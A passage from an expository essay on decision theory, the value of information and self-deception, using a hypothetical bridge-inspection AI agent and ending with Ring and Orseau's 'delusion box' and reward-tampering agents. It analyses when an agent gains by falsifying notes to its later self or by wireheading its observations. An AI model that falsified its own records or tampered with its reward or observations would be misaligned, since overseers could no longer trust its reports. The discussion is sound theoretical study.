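In the bridge case, step 1 gives the larger of −12 and 0, which is 0, and step 2 gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The two totals are equal only if the same act is best whatever the agent observes. If the city will close the bridge on Friday for repainting anyway, the note makes no difference to the decision, so it is worth nothing.

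Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the agent that looks first to a government that can choose the best tax regime for each American state. Total income after tax can be at least as high under that government as under one that has to apply a single regime to the whole country. They also point out that the result concerns expectations, so a racing tip can mislead someone even if listening to it was the better choice.

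Good's proof is about new observations, whereas Ayer had asked about evidence a person already has. Good replied that existing evidence is a kind of record, and that consulting it is an observation. For a person this is partly a metaphor, but the bridge agent has to open a file to find out what it knew on Monday.

The theorem covers erasing a note, because without the note the agent has to choose without looking. A more general principle, which Ahmed and Salow defend, also covers false notes. They argue that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. This can't hurt, because ignoring the answer is still one of the options, and adding options never makes the best one worse. The table lists all the options for the bridge agent. Whatever Monday's session writes, Friday's session will follow one of the four rows or a random mixture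 of them. An accurate note leads it to the best row, so a false note can do no better.

### Blurring a signal

The statistician David Blackwell proved a related result in the early 1950s about signals that are noisy but not false. Blurring a signal means replacing each reading with one drawn at random, with probabilities that depend only on the original reading. Someone who will act on the signal and knows how it works can't gain from blurring, because she could always take the clear signal and blur it herself.

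Suppose a faulty disk swaps the words "sound" and "cracked" in the bridge agent's notes with probability *f*. If Friday's session follows the note, it gets the best row of the table with probability 1 − *f* and the worst row with probability *f*, so its expected value is 8 − 28*f*. An error rate of 0.1 lowers this from 8 to 5.2. Once the rate reaches 2/7 (about 0.29), following the note is no better than always closing the bridge.

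Blackwell also proved the converse. If one signal is at least as useful as another in every possible decision, then the second is equivalent to a blurred version of the first. Many pairs of signals can't be ranked this way. For example, a photograph of the girder is better for deciding whether to close the bridge, but a traffic count is better for deciding whether to widen it.

A planted note does more harm than a blurred one because Friday's session is wrong about how the note was written. If it knew that Monday's session always writes "sound", it would ignore the note and close the bridge, for a value of 0. The value falls to −12 only because Friday's session mistakenly trusts the note. Even a note that was always wrong would be worth 8 to a reader who knew this and reversed it.

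### The price of a lost memory

A well-known puzzle about a forgetful driver gives another way to measure the value of memory. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both he will spend the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

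He gets 0 if he plans always to exit and 1 if he plans never to exit, but he does better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². His expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², which is highest when *p* is 2/3. He should leave with probability 1/3 at each exit, for an expected payoff of 4/3.

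Piccione and Rubinstein don't let the driver use any outside device to keep track of the exits. If he could keep an accurate tally on the dashboard, he would get home for certain and receive 4, so the tally would be worth 8/3. A false tally could be worse than none. If it read "one exit passed" when he reached the first exit, he would turn off there and get 0.

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) measures the value of memory as the ratio of what an agent gets with perfect recall to what it gets without. For the driver the ratio is 3. The paper proves that the ratio is never below 1 for an agent that acts alone and plans optimally, since such an agent can ignore anything it remembers. The ratio can also be much higher. In one example, Lenny has to choose "left" for the first half of a series of rounds and "right" for the second half, but he forgets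 everything after each round. His best plan is to choose at random each time. With ten rounds he succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, while with memory he would always succeed.

They trace such losses to two sources. The first is failing to recognize a situation one has been in before, which is the driver's problem. The second is chance, as with the bridge agent, which loses by forgetting because it couldn't have known before Monday what the photographs would show. An agent that faces neither problem can settle its whole plan in advance, so it loses nothing by forgetting how far it has got.

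Theorists disagree about how the driver should reason once he reaches an exit. Suppose first that he can't randomize and has planned never to exit. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now would give him an even chance of 0 or 4, for an average of 2, while he expects only 1 from his plan. He now has a reason to change his mind, even though he knew all along that he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed.

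The conflict remains even if he can randomize. Under the best plan, he reaches the second exit two times for every three times he reaches the first, so when he is at an exit, he should think it is the first with probability 0.6. If he could then choose a new probability to use from that point on, he would exit two times in three instead of the planned one in three.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there is no inconsistency, because a driver at one exit controls only what he does there and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. On that assumption, he gains nothing by departing from the original plan. Continuing gives him an expected payoff of 2 at the first exit and 1 at the second, or 1.6 on average. Turning off gives him 0 at the first and 4 at the second, which also averages 1.6.

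Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, replied that this assumption is reasonable but not the only one possible. The driver might instead assume, as Barton Lipman suggested, that he will do the same thing at any later exit as he decides to do now. Under that assumption, the only consistent strategy is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth 32/27 from the bar, slightly less than 4/3.

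More recent work connects the dispute to causal decision theory, in which agents judge an act by what it would cause. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, describe a causal decision theorist as asking whether he would do better by departing from the plan just this once, much as Aumann and his co-authors recommend. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), the choice of decision theory is also linked to how the driver should form beliefs about where he is, and researchers have studied which combinations of decision theory and belief rule would let a bookmaker take his money. The value of the tally doesn't depend on this dispute, because a driver who knows which exit he has reached gets 4 on every view.

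### When the result fails

Good's conclusion depends on several assumptions, and an agent may gain by losing or falsifying information when one of them is false:

- Looking is free, in money, time and missed opportunities.
- Looking does not change anything that the outcome depends on, including how other people behave.
- The agent's later self has the same aims, draws the right conclusions from what it learns and maximizes expected utility.
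- What the agent believes does not itself make an outcome better or worse.

An agent may do better without a piece of information if getting or keeping it uses up resources. Ahmed and Salow remark that nobody should pay every accountant in town to check the same tax return. In the bridge case, the agent should not keep the note if storing and reading it would use up resources worth more than 8. This is a reason to leave an entry out but not to falsify it, since a false entry usually takes up as much room as a true one.

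#### Other people respond to what the agent knows or intends

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check her intention. Once she has the money, she is free to change her mind and not drink the toxin.

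She knows that by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and that drinking can't affect which, so she will have no reason to drink. If at midnight she expects to change her mind, she doesn't intend to drink. She would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, but she can't form the intention that would earn it. The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or making herself forget the relevant facts.

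If the contract lacked that clause, an agent that could edit its memory could easily win the money by replacing its record of the offer with one in which the billionaire pays only people who drink. It would then sincerely intend to drink, and the billionaire would pay. At worst it would also drink the toxin, which is worth doing for a million dollars. Good's theorem doesn't apply because the billionaire pays according to the agent's state of mind, so an accurate belief about the contract costs the agent money.

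In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses a similar case, which he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery" after the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber threatens to start shooting the man's children unless the man opens a safe full of gold within five minutes. If the man gives him the gold, the robber may well kill the whole family so that they can't identify his car. If the man refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he is serious.

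The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. When the robber threatens his children, he says that he loves them and asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he complains of the agony and asks for more. Threats no longer affect him, so the robber can only flee. The man might hurt someone before the drug wears off, but Parfit thinks he was rational to take it, and calls this "rational irrationality".

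The drug changes the man's reasoning and motives more than any particular belief, but it works much as the edited contract does, because someone else can see the change and reacts to it. The man would run the risk for no benefit if the robber couldn't tell that he had taken the drug, and he wouldn't need the drug if he could fool the robber by acting. Parfit makes this point about promises. People won't make agreements with someone who they know will break his word whenever that benefits him. Such a person might do best to seem trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat, and he needs to become trustworthy only if he can't lie convincingly. So an agent that can deceive other people has less to gain by deceiving itself.

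Forgetting can also earn trust. Berker and colleagues imagine an investment program called Bobble, which a customer, Alice, first uses in a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, Alice catches it and ends the relationship. If it cheats afterwards, it succeeds in stealing her money. A Bobble that can't remember whether the trial is over behaves well throughout, because cheating is too likely to get it caught. Alice knows this and invests, and both gain. A Bobble with perfect recall would behave well in the trial and then steal the money, so Alice doesn't invest and both are worse off.

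*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to inventors. An inventor usually has to reveal an idea to sell it, and an investor who has heard the idea can use it without paying. In the model, each side sends an AI agent into secure hardware, where the inventor's agent explains the invention to the investor's. If the agents don't agree on a price, the hardware deletes the whole session. Suppose the invention is worth 100 with investment and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. Without the hardware, the inventor keeps the idea secret and gets 40, and the investor gets nothing. With it, they split the extra 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30. The investor gains because its agent's memory of the idea can be deleted. The scheme works only if the idea is not valuable enough to make breaking into the hardware profitable.

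Tewolde and colleagues describe a medical AI system that looks for blood donors. People may not want to tell it their HIV status unless it is designed to delete what it learns about those it turns down. Like Bobble and the investor's agent, this system benefits from having less information, not false information, and only if people believe that it forgets.

#### The later self has different aims or reasons badly

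Given the payoffs in the bridge case, Friday's session should open the bridge whenever the chance of a crack is below 1 in 11. Suppose it is so cautious that it closes the bridge if the chance is above 1 in 100. If the photographs leave a 1 in 20 chance of a crack, opening the bridge would be worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. But if Monday's session honestly reports that chance, Friday's session will close the bridge and get 0, so by Monday's standards writing "sound" gives a better expected result. The same is true if Friday's session reasons correctly but cares less than Monday's about keeping traffic moving. Economists use conflicts of this kind to explain why people might mislead their own later selves.

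Ahmed and Salow cite the economist John Geanakoplos, who showed that forgetfulness, wishful thinking and taking signals at face value can all make free information harmful. They argue that it can harm even an agent with none of these faults. Their example is an unmarked clock whose single hand can point to any of 60 positions. Someone who glances at it can judge the hand's position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these numbers are even, so she becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even, though it is odd. If the number is even, she becomes equally confident that it is odd. Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is odd, or the same for a bet on even. She would buy neither bet before looking, but after looking she will always buy the losing one.

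The example relies on the disputed idea that she can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. If she knew that her evidence was "52, 53 or 54", she could work out that the hand was at 53, because only that position would have given her that evidence.

Some decision theorists also doubt that rational agents must maximize expected utility. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In each pair, the two options pay the same in 89% of cases. Suppose these people could first find out whether they were in the other 11%. If they learned that they were, both choices would be between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, so they would have to abandon at least one of their original preferences.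 Ahmed and Salow conclude that, in at least one of the two choices, these people should prefer not to find out. Anyone who thinks such preferences are rational has to accept that a rational agent may turn down free information.

#### The belief itself carries a payoff

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel because she enjoys the suspense. If she first reads a plot summary that names the villain, the novel is spoiled and she will choose the biography. The summary is free and accurate, but she is better off without it because part of what she wants from the novel is not to know how it ends. Some philosophers would save the theorem by denying that the summary is free, since reading it takes away the suspense.

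The same can happen with a false belief. In another of Parfit's examples, a man learns that he is fatally ill and pays a hypnotist to make him believe he is healthy and forget the visit. He loses only the fee if none of his remaining decisions depend on his health, but if he still has to choose a treatment or make a will, he may lose more by acting on the belief than he gains from having it.

The bridge agent faces this trade-off if it cares about both the bridge and a bonus for each bridge that its notes list as sound. When a girder is sound, the agent gets the bonus by writing an honest note. When the girder is cracked, the agent can get the bonus by writing a false note, but the note leads Friday's session to open the bridge, which results in a loss of 100. The agent therefore gains by lying only if the bonus is worth more than 100.

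## People who gain by misleading their later selves

An agent can gain from a false belief if it values the belief for its own sake, or if its later self has different aims. These are two of the exceptions to Good's theorem, and economists have built a model of each to explain why so many people overrate themselves and their prospects.

### Beliefs that make waiting pleasant

Brunnermeier and Parker, in *Optimal Expectations* (2005), assume that people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes. Someone who overrates the chance that an investment will pay off is happier while she waits, but she also invests less wisely. The model looks for the beliefs that would make her happiest on average over her whole life. If she invests in one period and gets the result in the next, the quantity to maximize is

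W = ½ Σ p̂(s) × u(s) + ½ Σ p(s) × u(s)

Here p(s) is the true probability of outcome s, p̂(s) is the probability she gives it, and u(s) is her utility in that outcome, given how she invested. The first sum is her happiness while she waits, and the second is her average happiness when the result arrives. She can judge investments only by her own beliefs, so she chooses the one that maximizes the first sum.

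Suppose a person can put any share of her money into a venture that doubles the stake with a true probability of 0.6 and otherwise loses it. She starts with wealth of 1, and her utility is 100 times the natural logarithm of her final wealth. If she believes the chance of success is *q*, the best share for her to invest is 2*q* − 1.

| Believed chance of success | Share invested | Utility while waiting | Average utility of the result | Average of the two |
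|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (accurate) | 20% | 2.01 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 0.61 | 22% | 2.44 | 1.99 | 2.22 |
| 0.82 | 64% | 22.18 | −11.18 | 5.50 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 36.81 | −29.11 | 3.85 |

If her belief rises from 0.60 to 0.61, she gains 0.43 while waiting and loses only 0.02 in results. The loss is small because 20% is the best share to invest, and a slight departure from it barely changes the results. Economists call this a first-order gain and a second-order cost. For small errors, doubling the error roughly doubles the gain but quadruples the cost. Raising the belief therefore eventually stops being worthwhile, and in this example the best belief is about 0.82.

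The same reasoning can explain why people buy lottery tickets. Brunnermeier and Parker show that someone with these beliefs may buy an asset that loses money on average if it has a small chance of a very large payoff, because she can then dream about winning. She needs the ticket to do this because the model lets her misjudge probabilities but not believe in impossible outcomes.

She doesn't choose her beliefs, either. Brunnermeier and Parker treat the bias as hard-wired and assume that she is unaware of it, since otherwise she could work out the true probabilities. They also show that accurate beliefs are best if well-being leaves out the pleasures of anticipation and memory, or counts only the last period. In their model, she never gains by using a false belief to change what she does, because the change in her actions only harms her.

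The bridge agent can have a similar motive. Suppose that, on top of the usual payoffs, it receives *w* times Friday's confidence that the bridge is sound, measured from 0 to 1. This adds future-belief scoring to its utility. If the photographs have shown a crack, a false note that Friday's session trusts raises Friday's confidence from 0 to 1. The added payoff then works like the bonus for bridges listed as sound, and the agent gains by lying only if *w* exceeds 100.

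Less conclusive photographs reduce the loss from lying. If they leave a 0.2 chance of a crack, an honest note leads Friday's session to close the bridge, with a confidence of 0.8 that it is sound. Writing "sound" gains 0.2*w* and loses 12, so lying is worthwhile if *w* exceeds 60. At a 0.1 chance of a crack, *w* need only exceed 10. If the chance is below 1 in 11, Friday's session would open the bridge even after an honest note, so exaggerating loses nothing.

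### Hiding bad news from a later self

Bénabou and Tirole, in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), describe someone who misleads herself to change her own behavior. She is present-biased, meaning she gives extra weight to immediate costs and rewards. When the time comes to work, the effort is immediate and the reward is not, so she gives up on projects she had wanted to finish. She would persist longer if she thought more highly of her ability.

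Suppose a student has a one-half chance of finding out early in the year that she has little talent for a subject. Later, she decides whether to work on a project that is worth 100 if it succeeds. Her chance of success is 0.4 if she received the bad news and 0.8 if there was none. The effort required, measured on the same scale, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and she learns the amount just before she decides. When deciding, she counts future rewards at only three-quarters of their value.

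If she remembers the bad news, she will work only if the cost is below 30, which is three-quarters of 40. Her earlier self, who gives no extra weight to the effort, wants her to work whenever the cost is below 40. So the earlier self has a reason to hide the bad news.

In the model, people can't invent memories, but they can make bad news harder to recall, though this sometimes has drawbacks. Bénabou and Tirole give the examples of tearing up a former lover's picture, starting a fight with a critic as a distraction, and drinking.

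The later self knows that she has this habit. When no bad news comes to mind, she asks herself whether there was none or whether she has lost it. Let *q* be the probability that there was no bad news, and λ the probability that she remembers bad news if she received it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that there really was none is

r = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − λ))

The more often she hides bad news, the less it reassures her later to remember none. The last column of the table gives the earlier self's expected gain from hiding a piece of bad news, if hiding it takes no effort.

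| How often the later self thinks she hides bad news | r | Confidence when no bad news comes to mind | Works if the cost is below | Gain from hiding bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0.80 | 60 | −1.5 |
| Half the time | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50 | 0 |
| Always | 0.50 | 0.60 | 45 | 0.375 |

Hiding the news helps her when the cost is between 30 and 40, because she does work that her earlier self considers worthwhile. It hurts her when the cost is above 40 and she works anyway. If her later self trusts her memory completely, she will work at any cost up to 60, and the harm outweighs the benefit. If her later self is suspicious, she will stop at 45, and the benefit outweighs the harm.

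All three habits in the table are equilibria, meaning that neither self has a reason to change her behavior given the other's. If the student never hides bad news, her later self trusts her memory, which makes hiding it harmful. If she always hides it, her later self is suspicious, which makes hiding it worthwhile. If she hides it half the time, she is indifferent between hiding it and not. Two equally talented students could therefore have opposite habits.

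Bénabou and Tirole show that the number of equilibria depends on how present-biased she is. This example has three equilibria if she counts future rewards at between two-thirds and four-fifths of their value. She always remembers if she counts them at more than that, and always forgets if she counts them at less. If she had no present bias, she would have no motive to hide anything.

#### Doubting the good news too

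The later self's suspicion also limits the gain. If the student always hides bad news, she can't be sure that she has talent even when there was no bad news. She then works only if the cost is below 45, rather than up to 60 as she would if she trusted her memory. When there is no bad news, this leaves her about 4.1 worse off on average. Over both cases, she does about 1.9 worse than if she always remembered.

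She may still be unable to stop. Her later self will keep doubting her memory, and as long as she does, hiding the next piece of bad news is worthwhile. She would be better off if hiding it lowered her payoff by more than 0.375, because she would then always remember. Bénabou and Tirole quote Charles Darwin, who followed a "golden rule" of immediately writing down any fact that went against his results, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than favourable ones.

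Bénabou and Tirole find that people can also benefit on average from hiding bad news from themselves, if effort is rarely burdensome enough to discourage someone who remembers no bad news. Her self-doubt then seldom changes what she does.

Because the later self reasons correctly, errors must average zero across people, but most people can still be overconfident. Suppose 70% of a population receives bad news and nine in ten of them forget it. If good and bad news imply the same chances of success as they did for the student, 63% of the population would overrate their chances by about 13 percentage points, and 30% would underrate theirs by about 27. So a survey in which most people overrate themselves isn't enough to show that they reason badly.

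People may also want to hide good news. A student who needs only a pass may work less if she remembers how well she did last time, so her earlier self would prefer her to forget it. Psychologists call this behaviour defensive pessimism.

#### A suspicious reader in the bridge case

The bridge agent can fall into the same trap. Let *w* be 50, so that Monday's session doesn't benefit from a false note if Friday's session trusts it. Now suppose Friday's session expects Monday's to write "sound" whatever the photographs show. It therefore ignores the word, keeps its original confidence of 0.8 and closes the bridge. Monday's session can then lie safely, because Friday's won't act on the lie, and it gets 40 by writing "sound" about a cracked girder and 0 by writing "cracked".

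Honesty and constant lying are therefore both equilibria. In a third equilibrium, Monday's session hides 40% of cracks, and Friday's session opens the bridge 5 times in 11 when the note says "sound". Friday's confidence averages 0.8 whether Monday's session always tells the truth or always lies, so constant lying earns no extra payoff from confidence. The honest agent also gets an average of 8 from opening sound bridges, which the liar loses.

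If *w* is above 110, the agent always lies in the only equilibrium, although it would still be 8 better off if it couldn't lie. It gains from a large *w* only if Friday's session is naive enough to trust the note.

### What people remember about themselves

Laboratory experiments show that people selectively forget unwelcome information. In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) gave participants, mostly students in Bonn, a ten-question intelligence test and placed them in groups of ten. They estimated their chance of being in the top half of their group, then learned whether they had ranked above or below each of three other members. Because these three were chosen at random, people with the same rank could receive different news.

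Some of them gave a new estimate the same day, and others a month later. Among those who had lost at least two of the three comparisons, the same-day group lowered their estimates by 14 percentage points, but the later group lowered theirs by only 4. Good news raised estimates by 11 points in both groups.

Zimmermann tested memory directly in another group of 119 people, paying €2 for correctly recalling the number of favourable comparisons. About 20 minutes after the feedback, all but one person remembered it. After a month, 91% of those with good news recalled it correctly, compared with 50% of those with bad news. A quarter of those with bad news chose "I don't recall", which earned nothing, although a guess might have won the €2.

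When Zimmermann offered another group €50 for a correct answer, recall of bad news rose by 27 points to 77% and no longer differed significantly from recall of good news. The payment came as a surprise, so it couldn't have made people memorize the feedback more carefully. Many of them must have kept some trace of it that they could recover with effort. The bridge agent can't recover a note this way if it deletes the only copy. The €50 sessions took place more than a year after the €2 sessions, so the two groups were not randomly assigned at the same time.

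Warning people in advance also helped. In another group, Zimmermann announced on the first day that participants would have to judge their rank accurately in a month. Those who had received bad news then kept their estimates about 16 points lower.

These results support Bénabou and Tirole's assumption that people can make bad news harder to recall. They don't show how much people take this tendency in themselves into account, which determines whether the student's trap can arise. Zimmermann notes that the study's design could not measure this well.

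#### Remembering one's own generosity

Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, ran five experiments with 3,190 participants. Each participant made five decisions about how to split money with anonymous partners. A few minutes later, they took a surprise memory test on how much they had given on average, with a bonus for accuracy.

In four of the experiments, the researchers also asked participants what split would be fair. People who had given less than they considered fair remembered giving more than they had. In the three experiments where they chose freely, their average errors were 0.54, 0.30 and 0.40 standard deviations. People who had given at least what they considered fair showed almost no bias, even if they had given little.

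The misremembering doesn't seem to come from people forgetting their choices and innocently guessing that they had done what they thought was fair. If it did, those who had given more than their standard should have remembered giving less, and they didn't. Carlson and colleagues also think it unlikely that participants lied to look generous, because the choices were anonymous and the experimenters could check the answers.

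In the last experiment, the researchers made 579 people repeat an earlier participant's exact choices and told them they were not responsible for the amounts. The group as a whole showed no significant bias, but those whose forced choices fell short of their own standard showed a significant bias of 0.28 standard deviations. The bias was 0.50 among those who still felt somewhat responsible and 0.05 among those who felt no responsibility. This fits a motive to protect one's self-image, but the researchers did not randomly assign feelings of responsibility, and they acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in other ways.

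#### Managers and their rankings

*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) studied about 230 managers at a chain of food and drink stores. The managers compete for a quarterly bonus, and each receives the full ranking. The researchers asked them to predict their next result and to recall one they had received about two months earlier.

Judged against a forecast based on their past results, 48% of the managers were overconfident and 21% underconfident. Experienced managers were about as overconfident as the rest. The top performers remembered their results accurately, while the others made many errors, mostly in their own favour. Managers with flattering memories were especially likely to make overconfident predictions.

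Some of this pattern could arise without any motive. Managers in the top group can only misremember their result as lower, and those in the bottom group can only misremember it as higher. The link between memory and prediction is also only a correlation. Confidence might affect memory, rather than the reverse, because people more easily recall things that fit what they already think. Zimmermann considered this explanation in the laboratory and found that even people who had been pessimistic about their test remembered good news better than bad.

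Huffman and colleagues mention other possible sources of overconfidence, such as starting with too high an opinion of oneself and underestimating how informative results are. These could explain slow learning, but they don't by themselves explain why people misremember a published ranking. Conlon points to studies of self-control and stock market returns that also found biased memories alongside biased expectations.

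#### Results that did not hold up

Some findings in this area are less well supported. In 2016, Maryam Kouchaki and Francesca Gino reported that people remember their own unethical acts less clearly than their ethical ones. Some of their participants had only imagined cheating, and in 2018 Matthew Stanley and colleagues failed to replicate the effect for imagined acts. There is also reason to expect the opposite effect, because people tend to remember emotional events well and serious wrongdoing can be emotional.

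Researchers also disagree about whether people give more weight to good news than to bad when they first hear it. Two early studies found that they do, but several later ones found no difference, and Zimmermann found only weak evidence of one. The evidence is stronger for selective forgetting over weeks than for an immediate bias.

Mood is another possible explanation that doesn't require a motive. Walter Mischel and colleagues found in 1976 that people in a good mood remembered their favourable traits better, while people in a bad mood showed the opposite pattern. If people are usually in a fairly good mood, they will tend to remember good news even if they have no wish to forget the bad.

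### What an artificial agent would need

Brunnermeier and Parker's model applies to an artificial agent only if the agent's utility or reward depends on what it expects, not just on what happens. If the city rewards the bridge agent only for the bridge's actual safety, the agent gets no reward for being confident. But a designer could accidentally reward confidence, for instance by rewarding each session for its own forecast of success.

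Bénabou and Tirole's model requires a later session that weighs the same outcomes differently, but the agent need not value its beliefs. The difference can come from present bias, or from overcaution, as in the earlier example of the Friday session. A session penalized for every step might also abandon a long repair plan that Monday's session wanted it to finish. If all the sessions share the same aims and reason well, the motive to mislead a later session disappears.

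The two motives lead to different behaviour when a belief can't affect any decision. Suppose the city will close the bridge for repainting regardless of the note. An agent that values Friday's confidence can now falsify the note without risking a collapse, so it gains from doing so for any positive *w*, as long as Friday's session gives the word "sound" some weight. An agent that only wanted to overcome Friday's excessive caution has no reason to falsify the note.

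## The delusion box: agents that control their own observations

An agent that can control what it observes may have no need to falsify its notes. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what four kinds of idealized agent would do with a delusion box, which lets an agent control its own observations. They concluded that all would use it except an agent that wants only to learn about its environment.

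### How the box works

The four agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives shorter programs a higher initial probability. It discards any program that its history contradicts, then picks the action with the highest expected reward according to the programs that remain. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows what an agent would do if computing power didn't limit its planning. Ring and Orseau changed only what the agent maximizes and how it weighs the future. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extended AIXI to any continuous utility function and proved that an optimal plan exists for the resulting agents.

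Ring and Orseau place the box between the agent and the rest of the world, which they call the inner environment. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and also writes a small program, *d*. The inner environment responds to the action with an observation, *o*. The box runs *d* on *o*, and the agent receives the result, *d*(*o*). At first the program returns *o* unchanged, so the agent sees the world as it is. If the bridge agent had such a box, it could write a program that ignores the camera and always returns a photograph of a sound girder.

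The agent does not initially know that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as confident of the box's existence as their arguments require.

| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward agent | Total reward over a fixed number of steps, where each observation includes a reward from 0 to 1 | Sets every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeker | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, which loses half its value with each step of delay | Shows itself the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
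| Prediction-seeker | The number of times it correctly predicts its next observation | Shows itself something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeker | How much it will know about its environment at a distant time | Does not use it consistently |

Ring and Orseau call these conclusions "statements" and support them with "arguments", giving proofs only where they could. The reward agent's case is the easiest to check.

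### When a reward agent uses the box

Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward the agent expects if the box exists and the agent leaves it alone.

1. If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't. Its expected reward is at least P.
2. If it leaves the box alone, it gets r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. Its expected reward is at most P × r + (1 − P), which equals 1 − P(1 − r).
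3. Using the box is therefore better if P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r).
4. Rearranging gives P > 1/(2 − r).

If r is 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. At a probability of 0.75, trying the box is worth at least 0.75, and leaving it alone at most 0.70. If r is 0.9, the threshold rises to 0.91, because an agent that already does well has less to gain from the box.

These thresholds are upper limits, because the derivation assumes the worst about a failed attempt and the best about a world without a box. The agent may well try the box at a lower P. Suppose it expects 0.6 from honest work whether or not there is a box, and nothing from a failed attempt. It will then try the box once P passes 0.6. If it loses nothing by a failed attempt, any chance that the box exists is enough.

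A designer might hope that the agent will come to understand reward as a sign that the world is in good order. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* argues that experience can't teach it this. Whenever a good state of the world has led to a high reward, the agent may conclude that what satisfied its designers was the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that. (A language model that grades its own work, the case in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, has a more direct hold on its reward.)

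### Goals and predictions

The goal-seeker compares how long it would take to reach its goal honestly with how long it would take to fake the observations. The goal loses half its value with each step, so each step saved by faking halves the confidence the agent needs in the box. Suppose the bridge agent's goal is to see a photograph of a repaired girder. A repair takes six steps, and the box can show the photograph in one. Faking saves five steps, so the agent will use the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 32 (about 3%) chance that the box exists. The threshold is this low because the agent is extremely impatient. If the goal lost only a tenth of its value with each step, the threshold would be about 59%.

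Ring and Orseau analyze the prediction-seeking agent by counting its mistakes. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the possible environments, weighted by probability, so the agent makes few mistakes before it learns something it already thought fairly likely. Suppose it initially assigns a probability of 1/8 to the box existing and one in a million to the exact world it is in. It will make about 3 mistakes before it is convinced that the box exists, but about 20 before it has identified the exact world. It therefore discovers the box while it still often mispredicts the world. It can then use the box to show itself an endless row of zeros and predict every one correctly.

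### What the agents can still see

A reward agent can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of the observation unchanged, so it could still see a girder crack while its reward stays at 1. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker can't do this, because what they maximize depends on the observations themselves. They have to replace those observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau compare this self-delusion with human drug use and think the blinded agents are the closer match, since the reward agent can still reason and take in information.

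Despite the box's name, none of these agents has to believe anything false. An agent's history includes its own actions, such as writing programs for the box. If the bridge agent shows itself a repaired girder, it can work out that the picture came from its own program and reveals nothing about the bridge, so it doesn't know the girder's condition but isn't deceived about it.

These agents therefore use present-belief scoring. They accurately predict what they will observe and choose the box because their utility depends on those observations, much as someone who desires only pleasant experiences can knowingly enter Nozick's tank. Accurate information about the girder is worthless to them unless it helps them get the observations they want. To acquire a false belief as well, an agent would have to lose its record of the program. (Bill Hibbard's 2012 reply was to define utility over the agent's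 model of the world instead of its observations.)

### The dark room

If minds work to minimize surprise, as some theories hold, animals might be expected to behave like the prediction-seeker. Critics of these theories commonly ask why animals don't simply find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The best-known such theory is Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which holds that living things persist by keeping a quantity called free energy low. Free energy is an upper limit on surprise, which here means how improbable a sensation is according to the creature's model of the world.

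Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, discuss the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist replies that a dark room is unsurprising only to a creature that expects one. Suppose an animal's model assigns a probability of 0.99 to seeing one of eight equally likely daylight scenes, and 0.01 to darkness. Each daylight scene then has a surprise of about 3 bits, and darkness has 6.6 bits, even though darkness never changes. Animals that evolved to live in caves do stay in the dark.

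The theorist worries that this makes the principle true by definition, because any behaviour minimizes surprise under some model. The philosopher partly agrees, calling the account "a little bit too accommodating".

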